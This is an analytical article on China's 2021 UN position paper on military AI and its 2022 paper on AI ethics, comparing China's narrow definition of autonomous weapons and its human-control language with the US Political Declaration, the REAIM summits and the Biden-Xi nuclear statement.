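# China's UN position papers on military AI (2021) and AI ethics (2022)

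## The UN weapons convention and China's definition of autonomous weapons

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of artificial intelligence to the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a second paper, on the ethical governance of AI, to the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2022 (China Justice Observer, 2022). The 2021 paper includes a clause on keeping weapons under human control. How much the clause would require of an army depends on which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), commonly described as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. That question was in dispute before the 2021 paper, and China has its own, very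 narrow definition.

### The convention and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in October 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose a further protocol at any time, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. China has accepted all five protocols, though the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains that a state has to accept only two to join.

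China has twice cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for rules on autonomous weapons. States agreed on the protocol in 1995, before anyone had used a blinding laser in war. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not other military lasers. By March 2025, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

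The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives every government a veto. The same rule applies in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body that has examined LAWS since 2017. Any interested state may attend the group's sessions, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups, and 84 countries came to the April 2018 session, according to Wareham (2018) in *Report on Activities*, an account for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records. This let delegates work on the content before settling whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. The parties must reach consensus again to act on whatever the group agrees. In November 2026 they failed to reach consensus on a mandate to negotiate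 a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

A position paper isn't binding, even on the government that wrote it, but it can introduce wording into the negotiations. The GGE's mandate required it to take account of proposals from the parties. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drew on states' proposals for the draft that the group negotiated over from 2024, according to his remarks to delegates in the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A government can also cite its paper later. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, still presents both position papers as China's proposals on military AI.

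### China's position from 2016 to 2022

China's early position was further from those of the major military powers than its later one. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) explicitly supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the blinding-laser protocol. China gave legal reasons for this. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and stated that they could not judge proportionality, which means whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. It expected that holding anyone accountable would be difficult, and thought states' existing legal reviews of new weapons were too uneven to help. It also warned that LAWS would make wars cheaper and easier to start.

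China took two positions in its 2016 paper that point towards what came later. It said that a definition had to be agreed before anything else could be discussed, and it rejected "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners favour, as too vague to use in that definition.

In April 2018 China submitted a paper that defined autonomous weapons by five characteristics. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noticed that the paper omitted China's earlier support for a binding protocol. It made a milder call for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. On 13 April, a few days after the paper, the Chinese delegation told the GGE that it wished to negotiate and conclude a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of countries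 in favour of a ban, bringing the total to 26. Wareham reports that when campaigners asked what the statement covered, the delegation answered that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production.

Within one week, China had omitted a treaty from its written position and called for one in a spoken statement. Limiting the treaty to use is less of a retreat than it may seem, since the 2016 paper also referred to a protocol on use. But it is narrower than the blinding-laser protocol, which China had cited as a model and which also covers transfers. Even so, at that meeting China did not join France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in rejecting any negotiation of new law.

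China set out its position most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), seven months after the first position paper. China (2022) circulated an unofficial translation in July, and the official UN document is dated 9 August. China proposed to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The five characteristics that China had used in 2018 to describe LAWS in general returned, slightly reworded, as a description of only the unacceptable class. China also conceded that autonomous weapons outside that class need rules.

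### The five characteristics

China introduced the list with the words "should include but not limited to", and then gave these:

- Lethality, meaning "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". A reconnaissance drone is out, however independently it flies.
- Autonomy: the weapon carries out its task with an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process". The demanding word is "entire". A person who takes part at any stage of the task seems to be enough to defeat it.
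- Impossibility for termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation". A working off switch takes a weapon out of this category.
- Indiscriminate killing, in that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The 2018 label was "indiscriminate effect".
- Evolution: "through interaction with the environment, the device can learn autonomously", and by doing so "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". China admitted that this one, like autonomy, still needed more specific criteria.

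Under the ban that China proposed, a weapon would have to show all five characteristics at once. The next paragraph of the working paper concerns systems "with all of the five characteristics", and a legal instrument would prohibit "such weapons systems". The list's opening words leave room for a sixth characteristic, but if a weapon must match every item, a longer list catches fewer weapons. On a generous reading, the five could still be warning signs, and a weapon that shows all of them merely the clearest case. The text does not rule out this reading, but it does not propose a ban on weapons with three or four of the characteristics.

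Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must be "always under human control", people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Some weapons fall into neither the acceptable class nor the banned one. For example, a weapon that nobody can recall, but which distinguishes between targets and does not learn, lacks two of the five characteristics and so is not banned. It also fails the test for acceptable weapons, and China gave no rule for it.

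### A worked example: the radar hunter

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose one detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list, selects a radar that matches, and dives on it without human approval. Its operator chose the area, launched it, and can call it back at any time before it strikes.

It has the lethality. The target is a machine, but the charge is big enough to kill the crew beside it. (China also wanted the GGE to distinguish weapons against equipment from weapons against people, which might earn this one gentler treatment.)

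The munition probably does not count as autonomous under China's wording, which requires the absence of human control throughout the task. An operator who can recall it has some control, even without using the recall button. Most people would still call the munition autonomous, because it searches for, chooses and attacks targets without a person. It clearly lacks the third characteristic, because a recall ends the operation. Nor does it kill regardless of targets, since it attacks only radars. The munition may be unable to tell an army's radar from an airport's, which would be a grave problem under the duty to distinguish military from civilian objects, but that is still some way from attacking anything. It also does not evolve, because its list of signals is fixed before launch.

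The munition has one of the five characteristics, or two on the strictest reading of autonomy, so it falls well outside the unacceptable class. If it had no recall link, or if the enemy jammed the link, it would have three and would still fall outside the class.

Other states had seen the difficulty by the April 2018 session, where delegations disagreed over whether lethality, a "stop button" and self-learning belonged in a definition. They also discussed whether a system with a manual override should fall under the group's mandate, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). The group's later draft definition differs from China's. As of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a LAWS as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition covers the radar hunter,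 even though the operator sets the type of target and the weapon aims at objects.

In the 2025 draft, China's other characteristics are the subject of rules for LAWS rather than part of the definition. The draft prohibits LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate. For LAWS in general, it says states should make sure the weapons can be deactivated in time and should bar systems that significantly rewrite their own mission through real-time learning. A weapon that can be stopped therefore falls outside China's unacceptable class, while the group's draft treats that ability as something any LAWS should have. The comparison is limited because the group was describing everything it wanted rules for, while China, by 2022, was describing only what it wanted banned. Still, the 2018 version, which offered the five characteristics as the definition of LAWS, would have left out much of the subject.

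The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and China welcomed it. By then the description had gained an exception for cases where the attackers have chosen a specific target or group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the exception does not cover a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class. Radars are a class, so the description still covers the munition.

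### Strategic ambiguity or a balance of interests

Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read the 2018 definition as "strategic ambiguity". Kania argued that a ban on weapons with all five characteristics could serve as a symbol while implicitly legitimising any weapon that lacked one of them, including one with a failsafe for malfunctions. The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon far more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Kania also pointed to Chinese military writing on "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain an adversary, and suggested that the aim might be to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. On the day the delegation called for a ban on use, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous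 drone swarms.

The part of this charge about the text is well supported, as the radar hunter shows. The part about motive is conjecture, and Kania presented it that way ("might be"). The swarm contest does not prove bad faith, because China had openly left development out of its proposed ban. Kania also thought the Chinese military was unlikely to field weapons that nobody can control, since its commanders value central control and don't trust even human subordinates with much freedom. If that is right, the ban would restrict China very little.

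Eight years later, Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum made a similar case about the 2022 version. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (March 2026), Mako argued that the cumulative test leaves most autonomy permitted and that China had not changed it through the GGE's 2025 sessions. The permitted autonomy suits an arrangement in which a person supervises the weapon and can intervene but does not approve each attack. Such a weapon may still fail to tell civilians from fighters in a cluttered setting, and it becomes hard to say which commander is responsible for the result. Mako believes that China is developing many of the systems that fall outside the ban but names none, and concedes that the other major powers are about as secretive about theirs. Mako also says little about China's conditions for acceptable weapons. A weapon that cannot distinguish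 civilians would fail those conditions on paper, but each state would judge its own weapons.

China says its definition strikes a balance. In the 2022 working paper, it described LAWS as both a tool of national security and a humanitarian concern. It argued that autonomy at one link of the "killing chain", from observation to action, need not make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could undermine "the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". It also argued that agreement becomes harder as the discussion extends to more technology with civilian uses. That is a fair point in a forum where every state has a veto and several military powers oppose new law, and the blinding-laser protocol is a respectable precedent for banning a narrow class of weapons without banning similar ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since made agreement on definitions and scope a condition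 for negotiating a treaty.

The balance is weakest on the weapons China would permit. In 2016 China argued that national weapons reviews could not settle concerns about LAWS, because the reviews differ between states and their findings are not binding. In 2022 it wanted countries to choose their own measures for acceptable autonomous weapons, "based on their own national situation".

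## What the 2021 and 2022 papers say

Li Song presented the paper on military AI in Geneva on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Li described it as China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. He presented the ethics paper at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2022.

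The ethics paper was an odd submission to a weapons convention, because most of it is about personal data, biased algorithms, commercial products and public education, and the CCW has no authority over any of these. Its opening does name "the building of national defense" among the things that misuse of AI could affect, according to China Justice Observer, whose headline wrongly suggests that the whole paper is about military applications. Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, reported that the day after Li presented the paper, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that AI was beginning to influence military affairs as well as politics, the economy and society.

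### The eight headings of the 2021 paper

The English text of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is well under a thousand words long. It has a short introduction followed by eight headings, each with one paragraph of demands.

| Heading | What China asks for | Of whom | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
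| Strategic security | Prudent military use of AI; no pursuit of absolute military advantage; no escalation or miscalculation | Countries, "especially major countries" | "need to" |
| Military policy | No use of military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Countries | "need to bear in mind" that it "shall never" happen |
| Law and ethics | New weapons that comply with international humanitarian law; fewer casualties; respect for national or regional ethical norms | Countries | "need to"; only "strive to" for casualties |
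| Technological security | Human control of weapons; a way to suspend them; secure data; limits on military use of AI data | Nobody in particular | "must"; "should" for the limits on data |
| Research and development | Self-restraint; human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life; human responsibility; trained operators | Countries | "need to" |
| Risk management | Tiered and categorized regulation; no premature use of dangerous technology; less proliferation | Countries | "need to"; "should" for proliferation |
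| Rule-making | Talks that include companies and scientists; a universal regime; norms based on broad consensus | Countries | "need to" |
| International cooperation | Help for developing countries; no overstretching of national security; fewer barriers to technology | Developed countries, then "we" | "should" for the help; "need to" for the rest |

China used "need to" under every heading. It used "must" only under technological security, for three demands: human control, efforts to make suspension possible, and data security. These may be the demands China most wanted to press.

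Several of the demands would change little. Countries already have to obey international humanitarian law, and each could apply its own ethical norms, since the norms are "national or regional". Tiered and categorized regulation means rules that vary with an application's type and risk, but China did not describe the tiers. It came closest to giving an example seven months later, when it sorted autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

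China wrote that "the military use of AI data should be restricted". Read strictly, this would hold back most military AI, because armies need large amounts of data to train AI systems. China did not specify which data it meant or how tight the limits should be. It probably did not intend the strict reading, since its discussion of military policy took for granted that countries would go on developing advanced weapons.

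### Absolute military advantage

China asked countries to refrain from "seeking absolute military advantage" but did not explain when an advantage becomes absolute. In ordinary language, an absolute advantage would be a lead so large that no opponent could resist effectively. A smaller lead would be acceptable, and so would the advanced weapons that produce it. The request therefore mainly restricts whichever country is closest to an overwhelming lead and has little effect on a country that is trying to catch up.

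Li made the point more bluntly in person, telling the conference that "great powers" in particular "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. China is a great power, so this would include its own programmes. But the demand concerns a country's aims, which other governments can't observe directly. They can count drones and read budgets, and may still disagree about whether the buyer wants security or dominance. The demand about starting wars and pursuing hegemony has the same weakness, because governments rarely admit to either.

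### Human control and responsibility

The most important sentence in the 2021 paper says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second demand is weaker because it requires an attempt rather than a result. China did not explain which weapons are "relevant" or how much control is enough.

The difference matters for the radar-hunting munition described earlier, which its operator can recall. While the recall link works, the munition meets both demands fairly easily. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer stop the attack, but the operator's government can say it made the effort because it fitted a link and tried to protect it from jamming. It is harder to settle whether the munition is still under human control. One could quote the Chinese paper to argue that it is, because a person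 chose the area and launched it, or that it isn't, because nobody can direct it now.

China's other statements on the subject were firmer. In the speech that introduced the paper, Li called for AI weapons to remain "always" under human control, without the word "relevant", according to Huanqiu's report *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021). Li also wanted countries to draw up unified and effective safety rules in good time, a stronger request than the paper's "frameworks and norms". In July 2022, China's working paper on autonomous weapons made the ability to suspend a weapon a condition for accepting it.

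Under research and development, China added that countries should build in "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle. There is a good case for considering the whole life cycle, because an operator with two seconds to approve a target may approve everything, while the engineers who tested the weapon and the commander who chose where to use it had time to think. But China also wanted countries to consider the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics when deciding how much interaction is necessary. Communications are worst in heavy fighting, so an army could conclude that very little interaction is necessary there, even though mistakes are also most likely there.

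China said countries should treat the human as "the final subject of responsibility" and set up a way of holding people to account. This rules out the defence that the algorithm made the decision. But the paper has no rule for deciding which person answers for a wrongful attack, and the operator, the commander, the official who approved the purchase and the programmer could each plausibly blame another.

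### National security and access to technology

Under the last heading, which is about access to technology, China asked developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and it opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and "man-made barriers" in science and technology. The objection would cover restrictions on chip sales or joint research on security grounds, though China did not name a country or a policy.

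China based this on AI being dual-use, meaning that the same technology has civilian and military purposes. A restriction aimed at an army may also hold back a country's hospitals and factories. But dual use can also support the opposite conclusion, because a government that can't separate the two uses may see no way to keep AI from a hostile army except to restrict both. China itself wanted countries to reduce the proliferation of military AI, and export controls are a common way to do that. The paper contains no test for telling a reasonable control from an overstretched one.

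### The 2022 ethics paper

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, refers back to only one demand from the 2021 paper, that countries observe "national or regional ethical norms". In 2021, China applied those norms to developing, deploying and using weapons. In 2022, it described them as norms "for AI" and used them as the starting point for a paper covering almost every AI issue other than weapons.

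In the 2022 paper's section on regulation, China asks governments to put ethics first, prepare for worst-case scenarios and set up early warning of ethical risks. It also asks them to build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions". As in 2021, this leaves each government to decide what counts as ethical.

On research and development, China wanted governments to make developers keep AI under human control, improve the quality of their data, avoid bias, and work towards systems that people can explain and trace. It also wanted governments to "require" developers to strengthen their self-discipline and to include ethics "voluntarily", which is slightly strange wording.

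The part on utilization has the most practical content. China recommended evaluating AI products before use, training the people who operate them, preparing for emergencies and compensating for harm. It also said that people should be able to withdraw permission to use their personal data, and that governments should ban uses of AI that run counter to "laws, regulations, ethics and standards". Uses that break laws or regulations are already illegal, and what else the ban would cover depends on whose ethics and standards apply.

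On international cooperation, China opposed "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, a sharper version of its 2021 complaint about national security. It also called for international agreement on AI ethics. In its report on the meeting, Xinhua (2022) wrote "an international agreement", which sounds like a treaty. But the 2022 paper has no "an" and goes on to mention a framework, standards and norms that respect different countries' practices, so it probably means agreement in the ordinary sense.

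China reused much of the military paper's language in the 2022 ethics paper. It repeated the warning against premature use of technologies "that may cause serious consequences", but applied it to developers instead of countries. It changed "tiered and categorized regulation" to "tiered and categorized management". It also repeated the call for human control, extending it to all AI and adding the word "always", but left out the earlier mention of suspension.

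The main change is who has to act. In 2021 China addressed states about their own armies. In the four parts of the 2022 paper, China begins fourteen sentences with "Governments should", and in many of them it asks governments to impose duties on others. The word "must" does not appear in these parts. A government could carry out every recommendation by passing laws, setting up review boards and running training courses, without changing how its army uses AI. The four parts do not mention or exempt military developers.

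### What neither paper contains

Neither paper defines autonomous weapons. China had listed five characteristics of such weapons in 2018, but neither paper repeats them, and the word "autonomous" does not appear in the 2021 paper. Neither paper prohibits a named weapon or system, or proposes a treaty with a date for starting or finishing negotiations, though few would expect deadlines in a position paper.

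The lack of any verification is more serious. Human control often depends on software, and two drones may look identical from outside even if only one waits for a person to approve its attacks. To check another country's claims, a government would need some access to code, test results or records of use. In 2022, China wanted developers to make AI "verifiable" and "traceable", but it did not suggest that countries inspect one another's systems.

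The papers also leave out nuclear command, the systems leaders would use to order a nuclear attack. This is surprising in the 2021 paper, where China warned about strategic miscalculation, escalation and the loss of strategic stability. A false missile warning from an AI system could cause all three. China may have left the subject out because it submitted the papers to the CCW, which covers conventional weapons.

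### Ethics review inside China

The 2022 paper recommends that governments review the ethics of scientific research, and China was already building such a system at home. On 25 September 2021, less than three months before the military paper, a state committee on AI governance published a set of ethical norms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), and they contain several ideas that soon appeared in the military paper. Under these norms, humans are "ultimately responsible", AI is "always under human control", and people have a right to "terminate" its operation at any time. Where the translation has "terminate", the Chinese text, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), uses a verb that usually means "suspend" (中止), so it is closer to the military paper's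 "human suspension at any time" than the translation suggests. CSET noted that the norms had no enforcement procedure or penalties.

In March 2022 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a broader directive on ethics in science (AGORA, *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance*, 2022). Parts of China's position paper on AI ethics, issued eight months later, follow it closely. The directive calls for an ethical system that fits China's stage of development and its "socio-cultural characteristics". The position paper recommends that all governments build systems to fit their own stage of development and their "social and cultural characteristics". Under nearly identical rules in both documents, a joint international research project should pass an ethics review in the partners' countries.

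China wrote that its recommendations drew on "its own policies and practices", but it left out the directive's provisions on Party leadership of the system and on penalties. Under the directive, officials can stop a project, recover its funding and strip researchers of their qualifications. The position paper recommends "accountability mechanisms" without listing any penalties.

General rules for carrying out the reviews followed in 2023, and rules specifically for AI followed in 2026. Ten government departments jointly issued the AI rules, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The official text, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026) reprints, is dated 20 March and took effect when it was issued.

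Suppose a company wants to develop software that ranks emergency calls and sends out ambulances without a human dispatcher. It must first apply to its own ethics committee, or to an outside review centre if it has no suitable committee. The application covers the algorithm, the sources of data, the tests, the likely risks and a plan for emergencies. At least five committee members meet, including specialists in AI, ethics and law. They consider, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in it. Within 30 days they normally approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for changes and another review. (The unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has "approval after modification" for the last of these, but the Chinese text requires a new review.)

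The ambulance software also needs a second review, by experts chosen by the provincial authorities, because it makes highly autonomous decisions where people's health is at risk. The committee makes the final decision in light of the experts' opinion and generally checks the project again at least every six months. Systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health also need this second review, as do systems that can mobilise public opinion. China Electronics News gives the three categories in the same words as the 2023 rules, which included them in a longer list. A project can skip the expert review if it needs an official registration or approval that covers ethics, as some generative AI services may.

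This is much more specific than anything in the 2022 paper, and it supports the view that China was serious about its civilian recommendations. The match is weaker on public participation. China urged governments to guarantee the public "meaningful participation", but the AI rules reserve no committee seats for ordinary citizens and mostly mention the public in connection with education. "Ethics" also has a political side, since a draft of the rules required reviewers to confirm that a technology would not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order", according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. There has been little time to see how the reviews work, because the ministry launched a pilot programme in selected provinces only in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

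It is also unclear from the rules whether the reviews apply to the military, or whether any committee would ever examine the radar hunter. The wording about highly autonomous decisions in dangerous settings would fit a targeting system well. But the AI rules assign supervision to provincial and State Council departments, while the Chinese armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission. The rules neither mention weapons nor exempt them. The commission's science and technology body helped issue the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, so some military research may go through ethics review. However, those 2023 rules leave national security and state secrets to other laws, and they too name only civilian supervisors.

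## How analysts read the papers, and how they compare with the US declaration and the REAIM summits

### Reactions to the two papers

The journalist Tristan Greene called the 2021 paper "gibberish". Greene's main complaint, in The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), was that China said nothing about restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. That is correct, though China's other papers to the weapons convention cover such machines. Greene also wrote that neither China nor the United States had any rules restricting autonomous weapons, which is wrong about the United States, where the Pentagon has had a directive on them since 2012. The directive permits the weapons but assigns responsibility for them and sets guidelines to reduce failures, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military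 Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

Megha Pardhi, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in India, took the paper more seriously. In Asia Times, Pardhi wrote that China was formally acknowledging that AI could transform international security, and saw the paper's language of ethics and multilateralism as a bid to look responsible. Pardhi doubted that rules would follow, arguing that blanket regulation of AI isn't possible because the face recognition used at a checkpoint can also help an army find and kill an enemy leader. Pardhi also thought the paper's caveats might make it meaningless.

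Some of Pardhi's inferences rest on single words. Pardhi concluded that China sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction because Li Song had spoken of the "proliferation" of military AI, but diplomats also use that word for conventional weapons such as rifles. Pardhi compared the demand that nobody use AI to start a war with a nuclear "no first use" pledge, and doubted that such a promise would be credible. The comparison is loose, because observers can usually tell who used a nuclear weapon first, while governments routinely disagree about who started a war.

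Pardhi suggested several possible motives for the timing. The Chinese military might already have the AI it wants (Pardhi thought this unlikely), it might expect to have it by the time states agree on rules, or China might fear that it cannot catch up. The paper would read much the same in each case, so readers can't tell the motive from its text.

Chinese officials gave a simpler account. Foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said the aim was to promote "smart for good" and to prevent risks before they arise, according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military*. A comment in China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) praised the paper as an effort to lead international security governance and avert an arms race. In Geneva, Li added that China opposes using AI to undermine the "territorial security of other countries", as the South China Morning Post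 reported. (China does not count Taiwan as another country.)

The 2022 ethics paper seems to have drawn much less comment abroad, probably because so little of it concerns weapons. In *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022), Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised the paper's attention to the whole life of an AI system and its mix of principles, standards and laws, and found its values consistent with UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. Zeng had a stake in the subject, as a member of the state committee whose 2021 ethical norms fed into China's position. Without mentioning weapons, Zeng writes that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", the phrase that China had rejected in 2016 as too vague for defining autonomous weapons.

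### What Chinese military writing adds

Several researchers have studied what Chinese officers and engineers write for one another, which provides a partial check on what diplomats say in Geneva. Two months before the 2021 paper, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), at the American research organisation CNA, described the Chinese military's idea of "intelligent warfare", in which AI and autonomy dominate the battlefield. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by military officers, defence engineers and academics. It mainly covers the obstacles they saw, but also found that they regarded AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with the United States militarily or surpass it.

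This gives Pardhi's third motive some support, since the request to forgo "absolute military advantage" mainly restricts whoever is ahead. But the hope of surpassing the United States fits less well with asking all major powers for restraint, unless China thought the request would not bind it in practice.

China's military and diplomats are closer on human control than one might expect. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarised two articles from PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. In one, a naval researcher argued that people would remain integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology to planning and carrying out missions. The other predicted a move to "human-on-the-loop" command, in which people supervise without approving each action, an arrangement Mako later objected to. Both articles fit the 2021 paper, partly because its call for human control and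 for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life is so loosely worded.

Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023) annotates both official documents and Chinese-language research. Such work can show whether the army's plans are compatible with the government's public position. It is much weaker evidence of intent, because a newspaper article is not an order and its author may have no influence on negotiators. Chinese weapons programmes also do not prove that China was insincere in the position paper, which did not rule them out.

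Compared with its own papers, China's reaction to other countries' texts is better evidence, because endorsing one has at least a small political downside. But an endorsement may still change little. In the issue of *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) that covered the position paper, CNA noted that China had also joined non-binding UNESCO guidelines against mass surveillance, but did not expect China to abolish its own surveillance programme.

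### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The first version had twelve guidelines, and no other country had endorsed it. The final version, released that November, has ten measures. The table compares China's 2021 paper with the final text, as given in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

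| Subject | China's 2021 paper | Final Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human control or judgment | "Relevant" weapons must be under human control | A responsible human chain of command; no general demand for human control of weapons |
| Legal review | New weapons must comply with humanitarian law; no review procedure | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Testing | No test procedure; a warning against premature use | Rigorous testing within defined uses and over the whole life cycle |
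| Training | Trained operators | Training for those who use a system and those who approve its use, covering its limits |
| Senior oversight | Human responsibility, but no level of command | Senior officials oversee development and deployment of high-consequence systems |
| Ability to disengage | Efforts to ensure that people can suspend weapons at any time | Safeguards "such as" the ability to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system |
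| Strategic restraint | No pursuit of absolute advantage or hegemony; no starting wars | Nothing comparable |
| Access to technology | Fewer barriers; help for developing countries | Nothing comparable |

The Declaration is more specific about what a defence ministry should do. China's paper is broader, and its sentence on human control is firmer than anything in the final American text. The February draft called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reported, but the ten measures in the final text omit the phrase.

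The radar-hunting munition's recall link already satisfies China's demand on suspension. A government that followed the Declaration could still field the munition, but it would also have senior officials oversee its development and deployment, and would test it under the conditions for which it was designed. It would teach operators that the munition may mistake an airport's radar for an army's, and train them to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

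The Declaration is also loosely worded. It lists legal reviews and deactivation only as examples of suitable steps, so a government could choose others. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, note that the measure on senior oversight covers development and deployment but not use. They also explain that a system's data and design need to be open only to a state's own defence personnel. Other governments therefore could not check compliance, which is also a gap in China's paper. Steene worked on the Declaration at the Pentagon, so their reading is close to an official one.

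The US declaration and China's 2021 paper are both non-binding, but states that endorse the declaration say they "will" carry out its ten measures, publicise their commitment and release appropriate information about what they have done. In the 2021 paper, China made demands of "countries" in general and did not make a comparable promise about its own forces.

The omissions in each text suit the government that wrote it. The United States had little reason to renounce a military lead, and one of the Declaration's stated goals is to preserve states' ability to develop military AI. China wanted fewer technological barriers and said so in its paper.

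The US declaration also drew criticism. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in an American international law journal, quotes an official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots who called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The group wanted a treaty, which neither document proposes.

### Nuclear weapons

The February 2023 draft of the Declaration included a clause that governments should keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The final text does not mention nuclear weapons. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) noted the removal and urged the United States to seek agreement on the subject again. China's refusal to endorse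 the final Declaration is therefore not evidence of its view of that clause.

A very similar pledge appeared in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in September 2024. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China did not sign. Fortune ran AFP's report under a harsher headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Blueprint covered military AI in general, not just nuclear weapons as the headline suggests, and China did not say which part it disliked.

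Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) report the agreement in matching words. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

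The Lima statement is narrower than the earlier American clause. Suppose software analyses satellite data and reports incoming missiles, leaving a president a few minutes to respond. The Lima wording is satisfied as long as the president makes the choice, even if nobody has checked the report. The earlier clause would also cover the work that informs the decision, such as the satellite analysis, where a false alarm would begin.

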